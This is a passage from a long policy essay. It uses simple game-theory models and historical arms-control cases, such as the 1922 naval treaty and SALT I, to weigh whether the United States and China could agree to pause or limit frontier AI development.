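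The result is very sensitive to *E*. If B could use its secret lead to gain permanent control over A, a payoff of −4 might be far too mild. With *E* = −99, A needs 83% confidence even when it has a 95% chance of catching B in time. This is one reason people who agree about China's aims and about inspection can still disagree about a pause.

### When a revisionist would comply

The assumption that a revisionist always cheats is too pessimistic. A revisionist may value what it would gain by cheating and still decide that it would probably be caught. Let *W* be its payoff if it cheats successfully, *C* its payoff if it is caught, and *m* its payoff from mutual restraint. Here *C* covers everything that follows from being caught, including the renewed race and any penalty. The state cheats if

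(1 − *d*)*W* + *dC* > *m*.

With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above (*W* = 6, *C* = 0 and *m* = 2), cheating has an expected payoff of 6(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 only if *d* is less than two-thirds. A chance of detection above two-thirds therefore deters the state, even though its ambitions haven't changed.

If *C* rises to 2.5, B gets 2.5 by cheating even if A is certain to catch it, compared with 2 for complying. No detection rate can deter such a state, because it prefers the race to the agreement, as B did in the deadlock game. It might think it would win the race, or that a pause would leave it permanently inferior. Penalties could still change its choice if they lowered *C* far enough.

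Detection can therefore help A both by limiting the damage from cheating and by deterring some revisionists from cheating. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is a security seeker, a 35% chance that it is a revisionist with *C* = 0, and a 25% chance that it is a revisionist with *C* = 2.5. At 60% detection, both revisionists would cheat, so A sees only a 40% chance that B will comply, and it needs 67% for the agreement to be worth signing. At 70% detection, the revisionist with *C* = 0 would comply, which raises the chance of compliance to 75%, and A needs only 60%. The modest improvement in detection makes the agreement worth signing even though A has learned nothing new about B's aims.

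### What the model leaves out

These numbers are illustrative. No government can measure its payoffs from superintelligence to one decimal place, and officials who want a particular answer could easily choose payoffs that produce it. The formulas are more useful for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on.

The model makes restraint look worse than it is because it assumes B would never notice A racing, and so gives A the full benefit of racing while B holds back. If B also has an 80% chance of catching A in time, A's expected payoff from racing against a security seeker falls from 2 to 1.2. The confidence A needs that B is a security seeker then falls from 50% to about 36%.

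The model also makes restraint look better by assuming that a security-seeking B will comply, but B has doubts about A as well. If B needs to be 83% confident in A and is only 60% confident, it will race despite its peaceful aims. A would then be wrong about what B will do, even though it read B's aims correctly. This is why Jervis thinks a state should reassure a rival that it won't exploit the rival's restraint, and should sometimes make the rival less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would gain if the Soviet Union built missiles that could survive an attack.

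The model also leaves out false alarms, third countries and changes of government. A mistaken accusation could restart a race between two states that were both complying. A third country could race while the other two watched each other. Jervis says that even a perfect inspection system can't guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. He suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks much. This works well if a single breach brings only a small gain, but training a superintelligence may bring a large one.

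### The Manhattan Trap

Some writers believe that the AI race is already a stag hunt, and that governments have mistaken it for a worse game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, another name for the same game. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a race would be disastrous even for the leader.

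If a superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A project on that scale would be hard to hide. The rival might refrain if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. The leader would also have to control a system that could overpower the world's armies, and would be in mortal danger if it failed. The military advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if it were controlled, the few people in charge of it would hold enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this concentration of power would probably end liberal democracy there.

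Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives each state 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. This reading assumes that the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of the printed table. With those payoffs, the formula for a security seeker gives a threshold of one in nine, so a state should hold back if it is even 11% confident in its rival, without any detection. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this figure, but they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

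The low threshold depends on the payoffs assigned to a race. Katzke and Futerman describe being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state, yet their table scores it only one point worse than a mutual race. This makes sense if a race would probably end in war or loss of control. A government that expected to win the race safely would assign different payoffs. If it kept 10 for mutual restraint and 0 for holding back while its rival raced, but put racing alone at 9 and a mutual race at 5, it would need to be 83% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

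They also give an example in which the United States should race even though it believes the danger is real. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it races, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it races. If an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, the United States should hold back instead.

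Other researchers model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races this way but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that states value relative capability over safety. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a positive number that measures their rivalry. Suppose that racing adds 1 to a state's capability and that *ψ* is 2. Racing raises a state's security by 1 whatever its rival does, so both states race and end up at −1, when both would have been at 0 if neither had raced.

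That score doesn't include the danger that worries Katzke and Futerman. Suppose both states suffer an expected loss of *D* if either of them races. A state that races alone now gets 1 − *D*, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint if *D* is more than 1. But if its rival is already racing, the state faces the danger anyway and still gains 1 by joining in. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt when *D* is more than 1. Without detection, each state needs to be at least 1/*D* confident that its rival will hold back, which is 67% if *D* is 1.5 and 20% if *D* is 5. Much of the disagreement between the two models is therefore about how heavily governments will weigh the danger.

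An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Washington and Beijing will ignore the danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. They race even if catastrophe is likely, because they think the alternative is certain defeat. This explains well why a state would join a race that has already begun, but it is less convincing as a reason to race against a rival that has verifiably stopped, since defeat is then no longer certain and racing is still dangerous.

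### Does every state prefer restraint?

Katzke and Futerman assume that states act mainly to survive, not to expand. This is a fair assumption in a reply to people who say the United States must race in self-defence, but applying it to every state excludes the revisionist rivals that make restraint difficult. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust by showing they are reliably rational, since each would know that the other had no reason to cheat. But a rational revisionist state might have a good reason to cheat, and proof of its rationality would only confirm that it would act on that reason.

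The dangers they describe could still deter some revisionists. Suppose a state values world domination at 10 and loss of control at −10, and thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control. Its payoff from cheating successfully is then *W* = 8 − 2 = 6, as above. If it raises its estimate of the danger to 40%, *W* falls to 2, the same as its payoff from mutual restraint. Above 40%, it would keep the agreement even if it could cheat without being caught. A ruler who cares nothing for democracy might also fear that the people running the project would use it to overthrow him. So evidence that AI is dangerous could sometimes do more to sustain an agreement than evidence that a rival is friendly, although it would have little effect on leaders who dismiss it or feel they have nothing to lose.

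Great fear of a race can also help a revisionist. If a state thinks that a mutual race is worse than submission, it should hold back even when its rival races. The physicist Arthur Compton took this position on the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If a rival knows that a state will always hold back, it can demand concessions by threatening to race, so the state has some reason to hide how frightened it is.

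Fearon gives another reason to doubt that the AI race is simply a stag hunt. If two states both preferred mutual restraint and both knew it, they could presumably coordinate by talking, and he finds it far-fetched that so few players would fail to do so. The persistence of the race suggests that at least one government prefers to race, doubts that its rival prefers restraint, or doubts that promises made now will survive a change in power.

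### The commitment problem

An agreement between states that understand each other perfectly can still collapse if they doubt that its promises will be kept. A commitment problem exists when a promise is not believed because the party making it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts against it.

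Suppose two states dispute something that yields a benefit every year. Each has an even chance of winning a war now, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of the benefit. Next year, one of them, the rising state, will have much better AI and a 90% chance of winning. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 45% of the benefit each year, or 4.5 years' worth over ten years. If it waits, the rising state could expect 81% from fighting and will demand at least that much, leaving the declining state at most 19%. Even if the rising state handed over the entire benefit in the first year, the declining state would get only about 2.7 years' worth over the decade. Both states would prefer an even split to war now, since it would give each of them 5 years' worth, but the rising state would have no reason to honour it after the first year.

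In Fearon's model, war can break out even if neither state is greedy. The declining state fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects an attack. Fearon thinks such fears made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russian military power was growing fast. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that it couldn't be held to that promise.

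Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause the commitment problem behind preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength. A sufficiently patient declining state prefers to fight when *Δ*(1 − *f*) is greater than *f*, where *f* is the fraction of the stakes that fighting would destroy and *Δ* is the coming fall in the state's chance of winning. If war destroys 10% of the stakes, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30%, the fall must exceed about 43 points, and if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

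All-out nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so this model gives nuclear powers little reason to start one over AI. Sabotage or a limited strike on data centres might destroy much less, and quitting an AI agreement could destroy less still. Powell's reasoning applies to any step that lets a state secure its share, at some loss, before power shifts. A state that expects to fall behind under an agreement therefore has a motive to leave early, even if its aims are modest. The leader in AI might leave if its rival was using the pause to catch up.

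Restraint can also remedy the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own new strength, because this removes its neighbour's reason to attack. A limit on frontier AI could work the same way if it prevents the shift in power rather than just delaying it. An agreement that expires on a known date, or that fails to cover a new and cheaper training method, could leave both states waiting for it to stop working.

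Superintelligence would create an extreme version of the problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that a country which developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then make that country keep its earlier promises. The essay suggests building an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This might help, but other governments would have to verify that the system would refuse and that its owners couldn't retrain it.

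Learning more about a rival's aims can make agreement harder. In Powell's account, Britain became more confident after March 1939 that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and this made war more likely. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Governments that hope inspections and dialogue will build trust in an AI agreement should allow for the possibility that they will instead find a rival they are unwilling to satisfy.

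Fearon doubts, however, that rational states ever face true deadlock over war. Because war harms both sides, some bargain should exist that both would prefer. By the same reasoning, a deal may be possible with the revisionist that valued a race at 2.5 and mutual restraint at 2. If A offered it benefits that raised the value of mutual restraint to 3, a detection rate above about 86% would deter it from cheating. A could give something up and still prefer restraint, since it gets 3 from restraint and only 1 from a race.

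The form of the benefits matters because some concessions make the recipient stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands that he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared that he would use them to demand more. Supplying a rival with advanced chips could raise the same fear. Powell's analysis suggests that a state can safely make such concessions gradually if each step shifts power only slightly. Continuing becomes dangerous if another shipment would carry the recipient past a threshold, for example by giving it enough compute to automate AI research.

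## Equal and unequal terms, and why states reject them

States that object to an agreement's terms usually appeal to equality. But an agreement can equalise any of several things, and equalising one often leaves another unequal.

### Five senses of symmetry

Symmetry means equal terms for all parties, and it can take several forms. Equal ceilings set the same maximum for everyone, such as a single limit on the scale of AI training. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts training in this way. Equal rates of slowing require each party to slow down by the same proportion. Equal inspection gives each side the same access to the other's sites. Equal vulnerability means each party would suffer about as much if the other cheated. An equal final position means the parties end up with comparable capabilities.

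Suppose a leading state has 10 million AI chips and a follower has 1 million. The leader's best model scores 110 on some scale of capability, and the follower's scores 100. The leader improves by 10 points a year and the follower by 12, so the follower would catch up in five years. The two states then agree to train no new frontier models.

| Sense of symmetry | Does the freeze achieve it? |
|---|---|
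| Equal ceilings | Yes. Neither state may train a new frontier model. |
| Equal rates of slowing | Yes. Both stop completely, though the follower gives up faster progress. |
| Equal inspection | Yes, if inspectors have the same rights in both states. |
| Equal vulnerability | No. If a forbidden training run takes 10 million chips one month, the leader could finish it in a month and the follower in ten. |
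| Equal final position | No. The leader stays 10 points ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. |

This freeze would treat both states equally in one sense, but the follower could rightly object that it would stay in second place. Slowing both states by half would be only slightly better for the follower. The leader would improve by 5 points a year and the follower by 6, so the follower would need ten years to draw level instead of five.

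For the two sides to end up equal sooner, the leader would have to wait for the follower or share what it has. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one and giving both countries its models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader can let its rival catch up whenever it chooses. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because a state could keep a better model secret, so they want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world. They would also give each country roughly half of the compute for running the models, since a state with a ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

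A freeze can also benefit the follower. If the leader were improving by 12 points a year and the follower by only 10, the same freeze would keep the follower from falling further behind. A follower's view of an unequal agreement therefore depends heavily on whether it expects to catch up without one.

### The 5:5:3 ratio

Japan faced this calculation in 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford, and the Japanese navy was taking about a third of the national budget. The United States was much richer and could have outbuilt both of the others, but Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay. In November the three met with other powers in Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), built or under construction, if the others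 made similar cuts.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the treaty stopped the building of capital ships for ten years, and it limited any new one to 35,000 tons.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, so Japan could expect to hold it off, but at 60% the American fleet would be 67% stronger. Hughes held out for 60% because American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to fall back to that figure.

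In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan that they would not build new fortifications or naval bases in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan made the same promise about several of its outlying islands. An American fleet would therefore have to fight thousands of miles from its nearest major base, in Hawaii, which made Japan much safer than it would seem from the tonnage figures. The United States gained equality with the world's largest navy without paying for its own building programme, and Britain avoided a naval race against a richer country.

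The Japanese delegation was divided over the bargain. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, thought the ratio restrained the United States more than Japan, because the Americans would pull much further ahead in an open arms race. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), considered 60% dangerous and humiliating. Historian Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) describes how their quarrel grew into a lasting split between officers who supported the treaties and officers who wanted to end them.

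### Japan's departure

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan won equality in submarines and about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States softened the heavy cruiser limit by agreeing to delay building some of its own. Japan's government accepted the treaty over the naval staff's objections, and the political backlash was severe. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died the following year. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and cited the London treaty in their defense at trial.

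At preliminary talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded the same maximum tonnage for every major navy. It also proposed to abolish or sharply reduce battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it classed as offensive. The American and British delegates objected that equal fleets would not provide equal security, since their countries had to defend more than one ocean while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. If the United States had to keep a third of an equal fleet in the Atlantic, Japan's navy would be 50% stronger than the remaining American ships, the margin Japanese planners thought an attacker needed.

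On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to terminate the Washington treaty. It repeated its demand at a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, and walked out on 15 January 1936 when the others refused. The limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of that year. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that restricted the size and guns of individual ships.

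### Whether the ratio made Japan revisionist

The case against the unequal terms is that they gave Japanese nationalists a grievance anyone could understand. In 1919 Japan had failed to get a clause on racial equality into the covenant of the League of Nations, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. Alongside these insults, the 5:5:3 ratio looked like an official statement of Japan's rank. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced many officers to retire for having defended the treaties.

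But the ratio for capital ships stayed the same from 1922 to 1934, so it cannot by itself explain why Japan's policy changed. The Depression hurt Japanese exports and discredited the politicians who had favoured cooperation. In 1931 the army, which no naval treaty limited, seized Manchuria from China, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League. If Japan wanted to dominate China, it had to keep the American navy from interfering, and a fleet sized for defence no longer seemed enough.

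The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so the gap between the American and Japanese navies was smaller than the treaties permitted. But in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits. The treaties were about to become worse for Japan in practice, just as its leaders were losing interest in the peaceful relations that had made them tolerable.

The naval treaties probably collapsed mainly because Japan's aims changed. A naval ratio of 70% instead of 60% is very unlikely to have kept the Japanese army out of Manchuria. The unequal terms still did damage, because the moderates who had accepted the lower ratio had to defend it at home for years, and their opponents could use it to remove them.

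### SALT I and the Senate

In May 1972 the United States accepted a smaller number of missile launchers than the Soviet Union when the two signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, including those under construction. The freeze started from about 2,358 Soviet launchers and 1,710 American ones.

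President Nixon's negotiators had reasons to accept fewer launchers. The agreement didn't cover heavy bombers, of which the United States had far more. Many American missiles also carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, so the United States had about twice as many warheads despite having fewer launchers. It also had no plans to build more launchers during the agreement's five years, while the Soviet Union was building them quickly. A companion treaty gave each side equal limits on missile defences.

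These arguments did not satisfy Senator Henry Jackson, who thought that the Soviet advantage in launchers would become dangerous once Soviet missiles also carried several warheads. Congress approved the agreement that September with his amendment, which asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed to equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. To reach this agreement, the Soviet Union dropped its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

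Japanese admirals in the 1930s and American senators in the 1970s both insisted on equal numbers. Each group could point to a military danger, and each disliked an agreement that seemed to rank its country below a rival. The United States was broadly content with the international order in the 1970s, so it is difficult to treat the demand for equality as a sign of revisionism.

### China and nuclear limits

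China has so far refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In 2020 Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms-control official, said that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. Beijing consistently argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

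Different kinds of equality conflict in nuclear arms control with China too. New START, the last US-Russian treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and applying the same ceiling to China would leave it room for a huge expansion. Equal percentage cuts would keep China's arsenal smaller than the other two. Equal inspection would put China at greater risk than the United States or Russia, because a small arsenal survives a surprise attack partly by staying hidden, and inspectors would learn where to look.

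Sceptics in Washington answer that China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. A state that wanted parity or more would also refuse limits until it had finished building. But a smaller power that feared a disarming first strike might build for that reason alone, so the refusal doesn't reveal China's motive.

New START expired in February 2026. By the autumn President Trump had signalled that he wanted three-way nuclear arms control on the agenda when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, though China Articles' *I ain't got 70 days* (2026) noted that China had rejected the subject many times. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reported that the two also planned to meet Vladimir Putin. After the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should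 involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, listed among the trip's main achievements an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The article mentions no nuclear limits, so China's refusal appears to stand in December 2026.

### Staying ahead and being held back

The Biden and Trump administrations have both made a lead over China the aim of their AI policy. Under President Biden, the United States tried to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the magazine he had assumed that China was determined to become the world's leading power and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other whoever won. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's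 AI plan calls winning the race "imperative". After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A government that has promised its voters a lead can easily accept equal ceilings, but it will struggle to accept an equal final position. Chinese critics have noticed this. In September 2026, Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Global Times is state-run, and its choice of experts reflects that. But Amodei's essay does combine pacing with tighter export controls, and an opinion piece from outside the two countries, The Brussels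 Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), makes much the same point. It argues that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States still leads. China is building power plants much faster than the United States, it adds, so a ceiling would arrive just as this advantage began to matter.

Chinese officials complained about being held back well before the calls for pacing. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times. Sullivan told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American who was recently in Beijing recalls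 bringing up nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow. His Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of official policy, though it fits Sullivan's account.

American officials have the opposite suspicion, that Beijing will claim to be behind and win easier terms, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that China trails by choice. He told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories complain of a shortage of compute, and that some say they may never catch up. Global Times, however, cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If the laboratory leaders are right, China has more to gain from a freeze than its newspapers admit,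 but a freeze would deny it the chance to draw level if the gap is as small as Global Times says.

### Trading chip controls for pacing

Goldstein and Salib returned to the problem in October 2026 with a plan that accepts China's complaint. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States threaten to slow Chinese AI by restricting chips, then give up this policy in return for a mutual slowdown. They expect strong resistance in Washington, and concede that without these restrictions Chinese systems could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. But they think a safety deal probably requires parity, according to the extract in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, because neither country would let the other pull far ahead.

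The mechanism changes the value of both of China's options, racing and restraint. In the deadlock game described earlier, a state refused restraint because it valued a race at 2.5 and restraint at only 2. If throttling cut the value of a race to 1.5, the same state would prefer restraint, and the offer to lift the controls would make restraint even more attractive. Under the threat, a follower that had rejected a freeze because it expected to catch up would expect to fall behind instead. Hughes had a similar advantage in 1921, since Japan knew that the United States could outbuild it.

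The Chinese delegation's behaviour in 2024 gives the plan some support. If the delegation turned a meeting about AI safety into one about export controls, then China wants relief from those controls and might make concessions to get it.

One objection is that the threat may not be credible. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to sell China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip made by the American company Nvidia. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) saw this as a sign that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy. China can also restrict supply. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, in October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, that applied outside China and copied a 50% ownership rule Washington had issued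 ten days earlier. GZERO Media judges that Chinese retaliation that year was effective and that Trump backed down.

The threat has become more believable since then. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts the chips Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts this rented capacity at about two-fifths of China's AI compute. Washington could go further by stopping exports of chipmaking tools. A think tank report discussed in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* projects that this could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. A projection that far ahead is very uncertain, particularly since China would try hard to build the tools itself.

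Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that controls strengthen this effort. When foreign chips become scarce, Chinese companies depend more on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. One Beijing development zone refunds 40% of computing costs to companies that use Chinese chips and 30% to those that use others. The companies then build their systems around Chinese hardware and find it expensive to switch back. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, write that Beijing has also been reluctant to buy the H200s it is now allowed to buy, and has reportedly said it will approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. If China already prefers to do without American chips, an offer to sell it more of them is worth less. Bessent interprets the weak orders differently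 and thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. Sun acknowledges that the cycle breaks down if Chinese chips fall too far behind to train competitive models.

There is also an objection in principle to bargaining with export controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that governments traditionally didn't do this, and changed the controls only when the danger changed. If advanced chips would help China's army, a promise to slow AI development doesn't obviously make them safe to sell. The objection is somewhat weaker now that the United States allows H200 sales to China in return for a 25% cut.

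The hardest problem is that the more China would gain from the lifting of chip controls, the more the United States would lose. If the controls could keep China far behind for a decade, Beijing should concede a lot to have them lifted, but American officials who want a lead will see little reason to trade them away. If the controls achieve little, Washington loses little by lifting them, but Beijing has no reason to offer anything in return. The plan therefore needs American leaders who fear uncontrolled AI more than they value the lead.

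The American concession would also be harder to reverse than the Chinese one. China could resume forbidden training within days, while the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in stages, or by renting out compute that it could later switch off, though Chinese negotiators would see the switch as another form of throttling.

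### What a refusal proves, and which unequal bargains could work

Rejecting unequal terms is weak evidence that a state is revisionist, because a security seeker would reject them almost as readily as a greedy state would. The same is true of building the enormous data centre in the earlier example. Rejecting equal terms is also ambiguous when, as with the common upper limit, terms that are equal on paper would leave one side more exposed.

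A state's refusal would reveal more if the offer removed the inequality it had complained about. Suppose that Washington offered to lift the chip controls and accept eventual parity, and that Beijing still refused to slow down. If a greedy state had a 60% chance of refusing this offer and a security seeker had a 15% chance, analysts who had put the probability of greed at 30% should raise it to about 63%. Some doubt would remain, since a security seeker might refuse out of distrust.

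Unequal bargains can satisfy both sides if each prefers the bargain to the race it would otherwise face, and if the weaker side isn't left open to a decisive blow. The Washington treaty met these conditions for a decade because Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for security in its own waters. In an AI agreement, a state with more chips could accept more monitoring. In the example of the freeze, the leader could place 9 million of its 10 million chips under continuous inspection while they kept serving customers. It would have 1 million left for a secret training run, the same number as the follower. The two states would have similar chances of breakout despite their unequal stocks and inspection.

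A fixed ratio of compute might also suit both sides. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States should aim for a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one, and export chips that match the quality of those China can make. The conditions on H200 sales already set a ratio of sorts, since they cap shipments to China at half of domestic American sales. A guaranteed disadvantage of three to one would be a good deal for China if it expected a disadvantage of 100 to one, but not if it expected to catch up. A date for renegotiation would make the ratio easier to accept, since Beijing could tell its critics that second place was temporary.

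The agreement could instead set a common ceiling at the leader's present level. The leader would stop training and work on safety while the follower kept training until it reached the ceiling. The leader would lose its lead but keep its existing capability. ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind, so the United States would be giving up a fairly short lead, but it would want strong evidence that China would stop at the ceiling.

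A government that values being first for its own sake would reject equal limits on AI no matter how well inspectors could enforce them. This could be true of Washington as well as Beijing. If the United States refused equal limits that could be verified, a Chinese analyst could fairly treat the refusal as evidence about American aims.

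## What happened when earlier arms limits included a revisionist state

Japan kept to an unequal naval limit for more than a decade and withdrew when its aims changed. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the US government, thought this was typical. In *House of Cards* (1992), he used the naval treaties and the American-Soviet nuclear talks to argue that arms agreements reflect relations between countries and do almost nothing to improve them. If he was right, fairer terms and better inspection would not make an AI agreement with a revisionist state worth having.

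### Gray's paradox

Gray argued that states arm because they are in conflict, and that weapons matter mainly because of what their owners want to do with them. His 1993 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms*, opens with the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian, who banned the export of weapons to the barbarians in 455. The ban probably inconvenienced the Huns but didn't change what they wanted.

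His next premise is that hostile states will not accept limits that matter. A state that needs a weapon to get its way against a rival has no reason to give it up because the rival asks. It may sign a treaty, but only one that doesn't interfere with its plans or that it expects to evade. Friendly states could accept almost any limit but don't need one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes the same argument about Russia and China and notes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms treaties with Britain or France.

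Gray concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", which he called the arms control paradox. Payne (2020) explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* that Gray was also attacking the hope that negotiations would themselves make enemies less hostile. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under President Carter, similarly said that the political relationship with Moscow had determined the outcome of arms control much more than arms control had shaped the relationship.

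The premise about hostile states is the easiest to doubt, because two states can be enemies on most subjects and still both want to avoid a particular disaster. The argument is also hard to test, because Gray's followers can call a treaty impossible if it collapses and unimportant if it lasts. A fair test has to define "important" in advance. One fair definition is that a limit is important if, without it, at least one party would have built more or known less about the other's forces.

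### The argument applied to AI

Dodge and Hochberg, who see China as revisionist and AI as a means of shaping the world order, apply Gray's argument to AI. They think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that the rule of law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure Chinese ones did not, and because it is behind and would gain by slowing the leader down. They believe inspectors could not verify compliance, partly because AI models are proprietary. They advise going as fast as possible and denying China the chips and tools it needs.

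Claude wrote most of the paper's description of the state of AI, so the paper is better evidence of what treaty opponents believe than of what an inspector could see in a data centre.

China's second supposed reason depends heavily on the first. If both sides kept to a freeze, China would stay in second place, so it gains from slowing the leader only if it can continue its own development. The case against a treaty therefore depends on China cheating in ways that others would miss or tolerate.

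Their doubts about inspection are also in some tension with their preferred policy of denial, which requires governments to track chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing. If governments can do this well enough to keep China behind for years, some of the same tracking should help them monitor an agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union as precedents. Both states cheated, but other governments learned of it at very different stages and had different reasons for doing so little about it.

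### Germany under the Versailles treaty

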